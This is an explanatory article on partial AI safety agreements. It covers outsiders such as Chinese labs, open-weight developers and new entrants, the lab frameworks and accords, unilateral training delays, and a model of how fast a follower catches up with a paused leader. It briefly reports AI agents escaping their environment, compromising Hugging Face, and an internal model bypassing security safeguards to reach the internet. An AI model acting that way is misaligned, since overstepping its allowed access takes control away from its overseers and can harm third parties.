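# Non-signatory developers and partial AI safety agreements

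## Partial agreements, outsiders and the argument that outsiders block restraint

A partial AI safety agreement commits its signatories to develop artificial intelligence more carefully or more slowly, but some capable developers have not joined it. Any deal that AI companies could sign soon would probably be partial, because firms in both the United States and China train the most capable models, start-ups keep entering the field, and no authority can bind them all. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of competing labs, counts six signatories to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary undertaking of September 2026, and all six are American companies.

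A standard objection to partial agreements is that if careful developers slow down while others carry on, the careful ones may lose their lead, and the most dangerous systems may come from people who took fewer precautions. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, making a short version of this argument in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". The objection is older than the current models. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises a version by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which a slowdown would mostly slow the United States, and criticism would mostly discourage the most careful companies, so reckless ones would reach advanced AI first.

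### Signatories, outsiders and cheats

A signatory is a developer or state that has joined the agreement. An outsider is a developer or state that has not joined but can affect the result. A university group that trains small models does not count as an outsider, because nobody speeds up because of it. Restraint means giving up speed, scale or release of AI capabilities for the sake of safety.

A free rider is an outsider that benefits from others' restraint without sharing the burden, though people often use the term more loosely for anyone who spoils an agreement. For example, several labs might agree to stop training for some months to work out how to keep autonomous AI agents under control, and then publish what they learn. A developer that never signed would benefit from the added safety and the published methods, and it would win customers from the other labs while they were stopped.

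A holdout is an outsider that withholds consent the others need or want, often to get better terms. A Chinese lab that would sign only if Washington lifted its controls on chip exports would be a holdout. A free rider may refuse any terms, since it already receives most of what the agreement offers.

A defector signs the agreement but breaks it. For example, it might promise to halt large training runs and then carry one out in an undeclared data centre. Inspectors might catch a defector, but free riders and holdouts have made no promises for them to check.

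Three kinds of outsider come up often in the debate about AI. The first is Chinese labs, which Bessent had in mind. They answer to a government that American law does not bind and that may join or refuse an agreement on their behalf, so a lab such as DeepSeek or Moonshot could end up outside the agreement regardless of its own wishes.

Open-weight developers, including several Chinese labs, publish their models' trained parameters, or "weights", so that anyone can download, run and modify the models. Publication is hard to undo. If a developer later signs an agreement, people who have not signed it will still have copies of the models already released.

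New entrants are firms that did not exist, or had no capable model, when the others made their agreement. They can raise money and recruit experienced staff quickly. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reports that Humans&, a lab founded by former Anthropic, Google and xAI researchers, raised $480 million at a valuation of $4.48 billion. New firms are not necessarily hostile to restraint. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed Pacing the Frontier (2026), in which 1,171 employees of AI companies ask the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development.

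### From audits to a halt in training

How much an outsider can gain depends on how much the signatories slow down, which varies widely between proposals. A lab can accept audits and outside observers and lose very little time. For example, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, the AI company he runs, to taking in "embedded evaluators", third-party staff who have the same access as an employee and check whether a lab follows its own safety practices.

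Other measures restrict developers only when something goes wrong. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes a "mutual auditor", an idea from the researchers Alaga and Schuett. Each lab makes its own contract with the same auditor, who tests every leading model for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer and the other labs all pause certain research and development. A lab can also stop part of its work without any agreement. Axios reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

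The most demanding measure is a halt. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) takes as a test case Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035, with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Concern about outsiders can lead someone to reject a halt while accepting less demanding measures. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports speed limits on AI that improves itself but rejects a full stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first.

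### Two labs that trust each other, and a third

Labs that say they cannot slow down may distrust the other signatories, who could cheat, or fear outsiders, who never agreed to slow down. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, raises both concerns. Favaro and Clark write that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and that the incentive to defect quietly is enormous. They also write that a slowdown that "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe, a danger that would remain even if every signatory kept its word.

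*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) isolates distrust by modelling two firms and no outsiders. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, from a full stop to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, rises at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the danger is small, the firms race. If it is large, racing is no longer an equilibrium (a state in which neither firm gains by changing course alone), and the firms hold back out of self-interest, without government enforcement. In between, either outcome can occur. Restraint becomes harder to sustain when each firm can hide its newest capabilities for a while, because a firm that stops holding back then builds a bigger lead before its rival can respond. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms need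 to be open about their internal capabilities. Openness addresses distrust between the two firms, but the model doesn't cover how they would respond to a third.

Removing the distrust and putting the third firm back isolates the fear of outsiders. Labs A and B are level at the frontier, with the most capable models, and trust each other completely. They agree to stop all capability work and spend the time on safety research, but Lab C stays out. For simplicity, C takes one month to repeat what A and B once achieved in a month, so each month of the halt shortens their lead by a month.

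| C's distance behind at the start | Length of the halt | When C draws level | Position when A and B restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 weeks | not during the halt | C about 2½ months behind |
| 24 months | 2 weeks | not during the halt | C about 23½ months behind |
| 24 months | 1 year | not during the halt | C 12 months behind |
| 3 months | 1 year | after 3 months | C up to 9 months ahead |

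A two-week halt may be long enough to finish a round of tests or repair a fault in a monitoring system. If that was its purpose, A and B achieve it well before C catches up, whether C started three or 24 months behind. But if C started three months behind, each halt uses up about a sixth of the original lead, and six would use up nearly all of it.

A one-year pause is closer to what the more ambitious plans need. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If C is 24 months behind, A and B can pause for a year and resume with a 12-month lead and a year of safety research done. A second year's pause would let C catch up.

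If C is only three months behind, it catches up at the end of the third month of A and B's year-long pause. C has made no commitment to stop, so the frontier then starts moving again. A and B can restart at that point, with only a quarter of the time they wanted, or stay stopped and let C pull ahead. If they stay stopped, C will lead by nine months at the end of the year, or perhaps less, because it will no longer have a leader to learn from. This is true even though A and B trust each other perfectly. Slowing to half speed instead of stopping would only delay the problem, since A and B would still lose their three-month lead in six months.

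The month-for-month rule, which assumes that a follower takes as long to catch up with a halted leader as it was behind, is crude. In Gan's main calibration, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. A leader with a three-month lead could therefore pause for much longer than three months before being caught, or for somewhat less.

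### The argument in four premises

The case of the close rival and the year-long halt is the one that makes outsiders look like a decisive obstacle. Put generally, the argument runs:

1. Some capable developers will stay outside the agreement.
2. They will catch up before the restraint has done its work.
3. Being caught costs the signatories, or the world, more than the restraint gains.
4. Signatories cannot change what outsiders do.

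The conclusion is that even labs that trust one another should not hold back. This follows only if all four premises are true of the same agreement, and an agreement on audits may not satisfy a premise that an agreement to halt training easily satisfies.

Some developer will almost certainly stay outside, but the first premise is about developers who can affect the result. The premise would be false if every developer near the frontier joined, or if those who stayed out lacked the chips and staff to affect it. An agreement might need fairly few signatories. Favaro and Clark say that a meaningful pause requires several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions. Bessent assumes that China would refuse, so his remark would lose its main ground if the Chinese government accepted a serious offer.

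The second premise holds only if outsiders would catch up before the signatories finish the work they stopped to do. It would be false if the signatories had a long enough lead or could finish that work quickly. It would also be false if outsiders' progress depended heavily on the leaders, because outsiders learn from the leaders' published work, products and former employees, and would have less to learn from leaders that had stopped. One of the main points in dispute is therefore how much Chinese labs and others rely on learning from the leaders in these ways.

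How much it matters if an outsider catches up with a signatory depends on who is harmed. The company loses revenue and position. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a race among developers who wish, or claim to wish, to slow down, but who would be overtaken and lose their upside. For the world, the fear is that safety standards would drop. If one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful firms would no longer be able to continue their safety work. But if a signatory loses its market to an equally careful outsider, only its shareholders are harmed. There are also political fears when the outsider is a Chinese lab. Anthropic counts the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI among the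 greatest threats to a successful transition to powerful AI.

This third premise would be false if a lead were worth less than its defenders suppose. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a lead covers, how large it is, how long it lasts, and why models should count for more than manufacturing, energy or alliances. A leader that is overtaken may also recover. In one case in Gan's calibration, the follower passes a paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first after restarting.

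Another disagreement is about what careful labs would do with a lead if they kept it. Alexander wants to keep open what he calls "plan C", in which the safety-minded companies go as fast as they can, then use their head start to make the system safe, releasing it at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up. On that view, a month of restraint now means a month less of safety work later, when that work would be more valuable. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that the plan is functionally almost the same as openly jingoistic racing, because each side thinks it is the good one and accelerates. If rushing adds more danger than the head start later removes, then keeping the lead is the more dangerous choice, and the argument that outsiders block restraint rests on a false premise.

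The fourth premise treats the outsiders' behaviour as fixed. It would be false if signatories could deny outsiders something they need, reward membership or penalise staying out. Amodei wants to pursue coordination with China while keeping export controls, in effect betting that the controls can hold a rival back during talks. Environmental treaties offer a longer record. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance, perhaps through trade restrictions, but warns that restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. Outsiders may even adjust without pressure. In the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, when one lab cuts its research to the level that a common rule would set, its rivals slow down too, but only part of the way. Models whose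 weights are already public are the hardest case for anyone who rejects this premise, because a signatory might persuade or pay a developer to stop releasing them but could not recall the existing copies.

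## What labs have said and signed while others stayed outside

A lab that simply wants to go fast has a reason to blame outsiders, so its leaders' statements are weak evidence of what deters them. Their statements are better evidence when they distinguish outsiders from rivals they would trust. Dario Amodei made this distinction in January 2026, on stage in Davos with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

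### Davos, January 2026

In the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace than he and Amodei were predicting might be good, so that society could get the transition right, but that this "would require some coordination". He estimated that AI would match the full range of human abilities in five to ten years. Amodei thought it might take one or two, and said he preferred Hassabis's longer timeline.

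The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, said that Amodei could just slow down. He replied that he could not, "because we have geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace", and that an enforceable agreement for both sides to slow down would be very hard to get. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the problem would shrink to "competition between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out".

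This is a real example of the case of labs A, B and C. Amodei trusts B and gives C as his reason for not slowing down. But trust is also part of his reason for treating China as an outsider. He said that a deal would be hard to enforce, not that Beijing had refused one, so a Chinese signature alone would not have satisfied him. He also thought that withholding chips would change China's speed.

His confidence about Hassabis is harder to assess. He made it conditional on an end to chip sales, but by Beddoes's account the US government was then selling chips to China and racing as fast as it could. Hassabis mentioned competition between the companies as well as between the two countries.

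### Asking for the means to slow down

At Davos the obstacle was one country, but Anthropic's June 2026 text on AI that builds itself defined the outsider more broadly. Under Favaro and Clark's condition for a meaningful pause, an American rival that refused to join could undermine the pause as easily as a Chinese one. They added that each lab would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. eWeek's *Anthropic Warning* summarises their view that a pause by one company would have limited impact while other well-funded labs raced ahead, and that a useful slowdown would need clear rules for what starts and ends it.

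Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, points out that Anthropic's discussion of how to manage the transition never mentions the word "China", which he considers perhaps the greatest single barrier. He thinks a global pause is impossible without Beijing, and that Beijing is interested in safeguards largely as a way to reduce the American advantage.

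The employees who signed Pacing the Frontier in July included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's vice-president for AI safety and alignment. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further in a personal comment, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

Signing did not commit anyone to anything. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told her that they wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause itself. Schulman, of Thinking Machines, went a little further than the common text, saying he would like labs to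 start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

The statement therefore shows that people across competing labs agree on the problem. Nobody asked them to promise to slow down if the outsiders also agreed to, so it doesn't show whether they would.

### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei set out a plan in three steps. Each needs more participants than the one before:

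1. Each frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has promised to do whatever others decide. Amodei calls on governments to require the same of its competitors.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warns that some of this coordination is legally difficult and will need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and verifiable.

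He added that the steps need not come strictly in order, and that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, cites Amodei's view that the second step, pacing among democracies, can go no further than the lead American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down by more than that, he wrote, Chinese projects will pull ahead and create a significant risk to national security.

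On this account, labs can slow down while outsiders continue, but only for as long as their lead lasts. A longer slowdown would have to wait for the third step. American labs also share that lead. If one of them slows down and the others do not, the country's lead over China may be unaffected, but that lab falls behind the others.

In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei turned the plan into principles for a federal law. He listed risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of frontier AI development as a whole. The speed limit would be a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which developers could not use a much more capable new model to help develop later ones.

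Amodei also described how a lab might influence its competitors without any agreement, which he calls a "race to the top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice it has adopted, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

The mechanism is plausible for labs that recruit from the same pool. It would presumably be weaker for a lab in Hangzhou that seldom competes with Anthropic for staff, and weaker still if adopting the practice would delay a competitor's progress by months rather than just require it to give evaluators desks and access badges.

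In the November essay, Amodei argues against a halt partly out of fear of authoritarian states. He also writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That remark fits badly with the argument from outsiders, because they would still be building AI in that case. If he means it, his refusal to halt depends on his optimism about safety as well as on China.

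### Three endorsements, a dare and a refusal

The heads of the other large labs answered the September essay within hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the lab formerly called xAI, had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. He quoted the essay and wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis called the direction correct and said the details needed working through. None of them named a speed, a date or a condition about China in the remarks Berkowitz quotes.

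David Sacks, a former Trump official, was among the technology figures who spent that Saturday arguing that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. He then dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the essay was either a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that a company shapes to its own advantage, or an election-season stunt.

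President Trump also rejected a slowdown. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told journalists at his Irish golf resort that whoever wins with AI wins, and that he called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force. Because Amodei's second step needs government support, Trump's opposition was a more immediate obstacle than anything a Chinese lab had done. But his reason was also competition with outsiders, so the two obstacles are related.

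### Clauses that depend on rivals

Written rules are better evidence than remarks to journalists, because a lab drafts them carefully and critics can hold it to them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework listing the capabilities they would consider dangerous and the safeguards they would then apply. All three have tied some of their commitments to what other developers do.

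The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its own safeguard requirements if a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the rival has done this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

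Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025 version) argues that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless the whole field applies them, and warns that Google's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt something similar. For example, Google's security against theft does little to protect the public if thieves can take an equally capable model from a careless competitor. This clause is looser than OpenAI's because it has no test for deciding when others have done too little.

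Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* once had a footnote, much like OpenAI's clause, that allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then acknowledge the danger openly and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy, separating the measures it would carry out alone from those it recommends for the whole industry. It kept a commitment to delay development, but limited it to cases where it judges that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

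| Framework | What about rivals matters | What the lab may then do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | one rival releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards | lower its own safeguards, but keep them above the rival's |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | the field does not adopt similar protections | decline to adopt some protections itself |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | rivals are level or ahead | carry on developing where a leader would delay |

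OpenAI's condition is the hardest to abuse. Two labs that both followed it could not keep weakening their protections indefinitely in response to each other, because each would have to keep its protections stronger than the other's. A third developer with no such rule could still lead both to weaken theirs towards its own level. Anthropic's clause is the most relevant to restraint, because it covers the pace of development as well as the protections around a finished model. It requires a pause only from a developer that is in the lead.

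None of these clauses is specifically about China, and a lab in California could trigger any of them. They support the view that competitors outside a commitment weaken it, but give less support to Amodei's claim at Davos that the American labs could settle matters among themselves if China were not involved.

### Agreements signed without everyone

Sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and one Chinese developer, Zhipu. DeepSeek did not sign. Each company promised to publish a safety framework and to define thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

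Keeping that last promise could put a company at a serious disadvantage, because it would have to stop while DeepSeek went on. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has crossed them, so signing required almost no immediate sacrifice. When companies worked out the details, they added exceptions to account for rivals, as the framework clauses above show.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is much more detailed. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to the most capable models and requires developers to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, and proceed with a model only if they find the remaining risk acceptable. The Code does not cap computing power or set a minimum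 interval between models.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French lab Mistral signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The list of signatories that the European Commission published in August 2025 included no Chinese developer.

The Code is an imperfect test of whether the presence of non-signatories deters other companies from signing. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the AI Act if it sells in Europe, so it gains less freedom than it would by staying out of a purely voluntary pact. Meta's stated reasons for refusing also had little to do with non-signatories. It complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the Act, which shows that firms can turn down even a fairly undemanding commitment for other reasons.

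The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026, about two weeks after Trump had dismissed the idea of a slowdown. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. Microsoft and Amazon did not, nor did any Chinese company. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that the six agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Amodei says the Accord also advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. These measures may well slow a company a little, but they do not limit how fast it may train or improve its models.

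| Developer | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU Code, 2025 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | signed | signed | signed |
| Meta | signed | refused | signed |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | signed | safety chapter only | signed, as SpaceX |
| Amazon, Microsoft | signed | signed | did not sign |
| DeepSeek | did not sign | did not sign | did not sign |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all three agreements even though DeepSeek signed none of them, Meta stayed out of one, and Amazon and Microsoft stayed out of another.

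### Cheap commitments and costly ones

An obvious reading of this record is that outsiders deter labs only from commitments that require a large sacrifice. Labs sign promises to publish, test, report and admit auditors without waiting for China, but they ask for China's participation before agreeing to a halt or a slowdown longer than the American lead. Amodei's three steps follow the same pattern, becoming more demanding as they move from unilateral to global action.

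The reading fits, but so does a simpler one, that companies avoid burdensome commitments and mention China when they do. One way to tell the two apart would be to see whether American labs signed a burdensome agreement that the main outsiders had already accepted, but no such agreement has been offered. The closest case is Seoul, where the Chinese developer Zhipu signed and the terms were no stricter as a result. This is weak evidence, because Zhipu was only one of several capable Chinese labs and its signature did not bind the others.

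The experts in Nolan's account say that labs want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Distrust could also lead a lab to refuse a burdensome agreement even if every other developer had signed it.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from an American advantage over China of about ten to one in computing power and argues that safety advocates' concrete demands would change the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. Most people who want a full pause want it under a treaty that China would also sign. If the estimate is roughly right, the existence of non-signatory developers is a poor reason to reject audits and testing, and the labs' behaviour is consistent with their knowing this.

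A lab's unilateral actions are more informative than the agreements it signs, because no other party has promised anything in return. If outsiders deterred all restraint that puts a lab at a disadvantage, a lab with close competitors would not take such steps on its own.

### Steps taken alone

Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next generation of models in November. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. In an essay that month, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company would wait until January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic will use the time to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. No security incident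 prompted the decision.

Anthropic also adopted a shorter version of the waiting period that Amodei wants in law. For 14 days after it trains any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at improving later ones. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the period may get longer. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse, which has delayed some launches. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads.

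In September, OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI was responding to an internal failure, whereas Anthropic says it acted in advance. Lotz reports that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down for safety puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

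ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between about an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China, and almost half of a three-month lead over an American competitor.

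However, delaying one training run delays the company's overall progress by less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effect using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. He finds that the pretraining delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the six weeks, and the run that starts in January can use what they learn.

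The waiting period has a larger effect, because it would apply to each new model in turn. If every model starts helping with research two weeks late, the next one arrives later as well. Lifland's estimates assume that a lab keeps the rule throughout the period in which AI is speeding up its own development:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
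|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait, which Amodei proposes as law | about 2 months | about 3½ to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions, and the estimates for the longer wait generously assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even as rough estimates, they suggest that what Anthropic does alone delays it by days or weeks, while what it asks the government to impose on everyone would cause delays of months. One would expect this difference if competitors outside the commitment limit how far a lab will go by itself.

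Lifland's figures leave out some losses. A company that postpones a release loses sales, even if its research continues internally, and senior researchers who move to safety work are no longer improving the next model. Anthropic was well placed to absorb these losses. ABC News also reports an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in a stock-market flotation 11 days before the announcement, and its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading can have many causes, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster.

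### Whether the argument is self-serving

Critics have long suspected that technology companies talk about China because it is good for business. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out in *The Washington Post* the day after attending Trump's inauguration. In it, Wang told the new president that America must win the AI war and linked to a five-point plan for doing so. The investor Marc Andreessen centred an essay against AI safety regulation on the danger of Chinese dominance. Both men's businesses stood to gain from a government that wanted to move faster on AI and regulate it less.

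Sacks, in turn, thought the labs wanted rules that would suit them, and The AI Daily Brief lists similar complaints about the July statement: regulatory capture, virtue signalling, naivety about China, and an industry asking Washington to stop work that it could in theory stop itself. The last complaint is the most awkward for the labs because, whatever their motives, they could slow the work down if it is too dangerous to continue at its current speed.

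A self-interested argument may still be correct. Whether a Chinese lab would overtake American labs that had stopped depends on chips, staff and access to the leaders' work. The labs have also begun to do some of what Sacks dared them to do. Eleven weeks after his post, Anthropic announced its delay and its waiting period.

Unlike Andreessen, Amodei does not use outsiders as a reason to avoid regulation. He wants a federal law to be a floor that states can build on, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's reply to the objection about China: the United States has other ways to restrain it, worries about China must be balanced against the need for safety, and the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees with all of this.

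Anthropic still has some self-interest in the restraint on China that Amodei favours most. A ban on chip sales would hold back Anthropic's competitors and do little harm to Anthropic, which sells no chips. Mowshowitz also doubts the race to the top, because a company that leads in order to set an example pushes the others to build superintelligence faster. Anthropic might answer that it leads by less than it could, but the difference is only two or three days.

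Lifland considers the same outsiders and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show Beijing that the United States is serious, and then negotiate hard. If China proved determined to race regardless, American labs would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. The AI Futures Project adds in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from American models.

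If American labs are six to twelve months ahead of China, as Amodei estimates, they could pause together for three months of negotiation and still be ahead when they restarted, even if Chinese labs kept working at full pace. Anthropic could not safely pause alone, because its American competitors are within a few months of it. For a pause of that length, the outsiders who matter most to Anthropic are OpenAI and Google, including the man Amodei was confident he could work things out with.

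## How long a leader that slows down stays ahead

A six-month lead means that the follower's best model can do today what the leader's could do six months ago. Both were advancing during those six months, so the follower could take a different amount of time to catch up if the leader stopped. The AI Futures Project thinks that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China in raw capability, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs halted. It argues that much of China's progress comes from algorithms that Americans discovered and from distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and halted labs would produce nothing new to copy.

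If that is right, the month-for-month rule in the example of labs A, B and C was too pessimistic about A and B. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan turns the estimate into a model of two countries, one leader and one follower, in which the follower never slows down.

### Own research and diffusion

Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, an AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1, but because progress accelerates, the leader covers the second half of the scale in about the last three months.

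The follower advances in two ways, through its own research and through diffusion, which is whatever it learns from the leader. With slightly simplified symbols, its progress in a month is:

a₀ × e^(gt) × φ(B)/φ(0) + d × (F − B)

The part before the plus sign is own research, and the part after it is diffusion.

- F is the leader's capability and B is the follower's, so F − B is the gap between them.
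- a₀ is the follower's own research speed at the start, as it would be if its models had already reached 0 on the scale.
- e^(gt) is the growth in its research capacity after t months. Computing power doubles every six months, but it takes four times the computing power to double the speed of research, so capacity doubles once a year.
- φ(B)/φ(0) is the help that AI models give to AI research. It rises tenfold between 0 and 1.
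- d is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. Diffusion stops if the follower goes ahead.

How much a follower gains from diffusion depends on how far behind the leader it is. A follower far behind has a lot to learn from the leader and learns it quickly. As it approaches a leader that has stopped, it has less left to learn, so it has to close the last part of the gap almost entirely through its own research.

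### A worked example

In Gan's main calibration, the follower starts six months behind the leader, at −0.0585 on the scale. Diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start. The follower's own research adds about 0.00141 a month.

Suppose first that own research stays at that speed. Each month after the leader halts, own research closes a fixed amount of the gap and diffusion closes a fixed fraction of what is left. If a is own research, d the diffusion rate and G the gap at the halt, the follower catches up after this many months:

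(1/d) × ln(1 + dG/a)

Here dG is 0.106 × 0.0585, or about 0.0062, which is 4.4 times the follower's own research. The logarithm of 5.4 is about 1.69, and dividing it by 0.106 gives a catch-up time of about 16 months. That is roughly double the 7.7 months the follower would have needed at its initial speed of about 0.0076 a month, because diffusion fades as the gap narrows. The 7.7 months is itself more than six because the leader was accelerating when it covered the same stretch.

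Sixteen months is too long, though, because the rate of the follower's own research rises from 0.00141 to about 0.0032 by month 12. Its research capacity doubles over the year, and its models become somewhat more helpful. Solving the full equation with these inputs gives Gan's catch-up time of 12 months.

| Months after the halt | Gap left if the follower kept its initial speed | Gap left with constant own research | Gap left with growing own research | Diffusion's share of progress, with growing own research |
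|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| 3 | 61% | 66% | 66% | 70% |
| 6 | 22% | 42% | 39% | 53% |
| 9 | none | 24% | 18% | 29% |
| 12 | none | 12% | none | none |

The follower closes about 60 percent of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. A leader that extrapolated from the follower's progress in the first three months would expect to lose its lead well before it actually did.

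### Where the twelve months come from

The 12-month catch-up time is an input to the model. Gan took it and the six-month lead from the AI Futures Project, which offered both as judgments, and then calculated that diffusion would have to be 81 percent for both to be true. The model therefore shows that the two estimates are compatible and what they imply about the follower, but it can't confirm that the American frontier would stay ahead for a year if it halted.

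What they imply is rather extreme. The follower's own research is as productive as 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would be. Gan also tries followers that are still six months behind but do more of their own research:

| Diffusion's share of the follower's progress at the start | Share of the leader's computing power that would match its own research | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 1.7% | 12.0 months |
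| 61% | about 7.5% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | about 18% | 7.6 months |
| none | 50% | 6.0 months |
| none | 100% | 4.4 months |

The follower in the last row catches up in less time than its lag because it has today's computing power, while the leader had less when it made the same progress.

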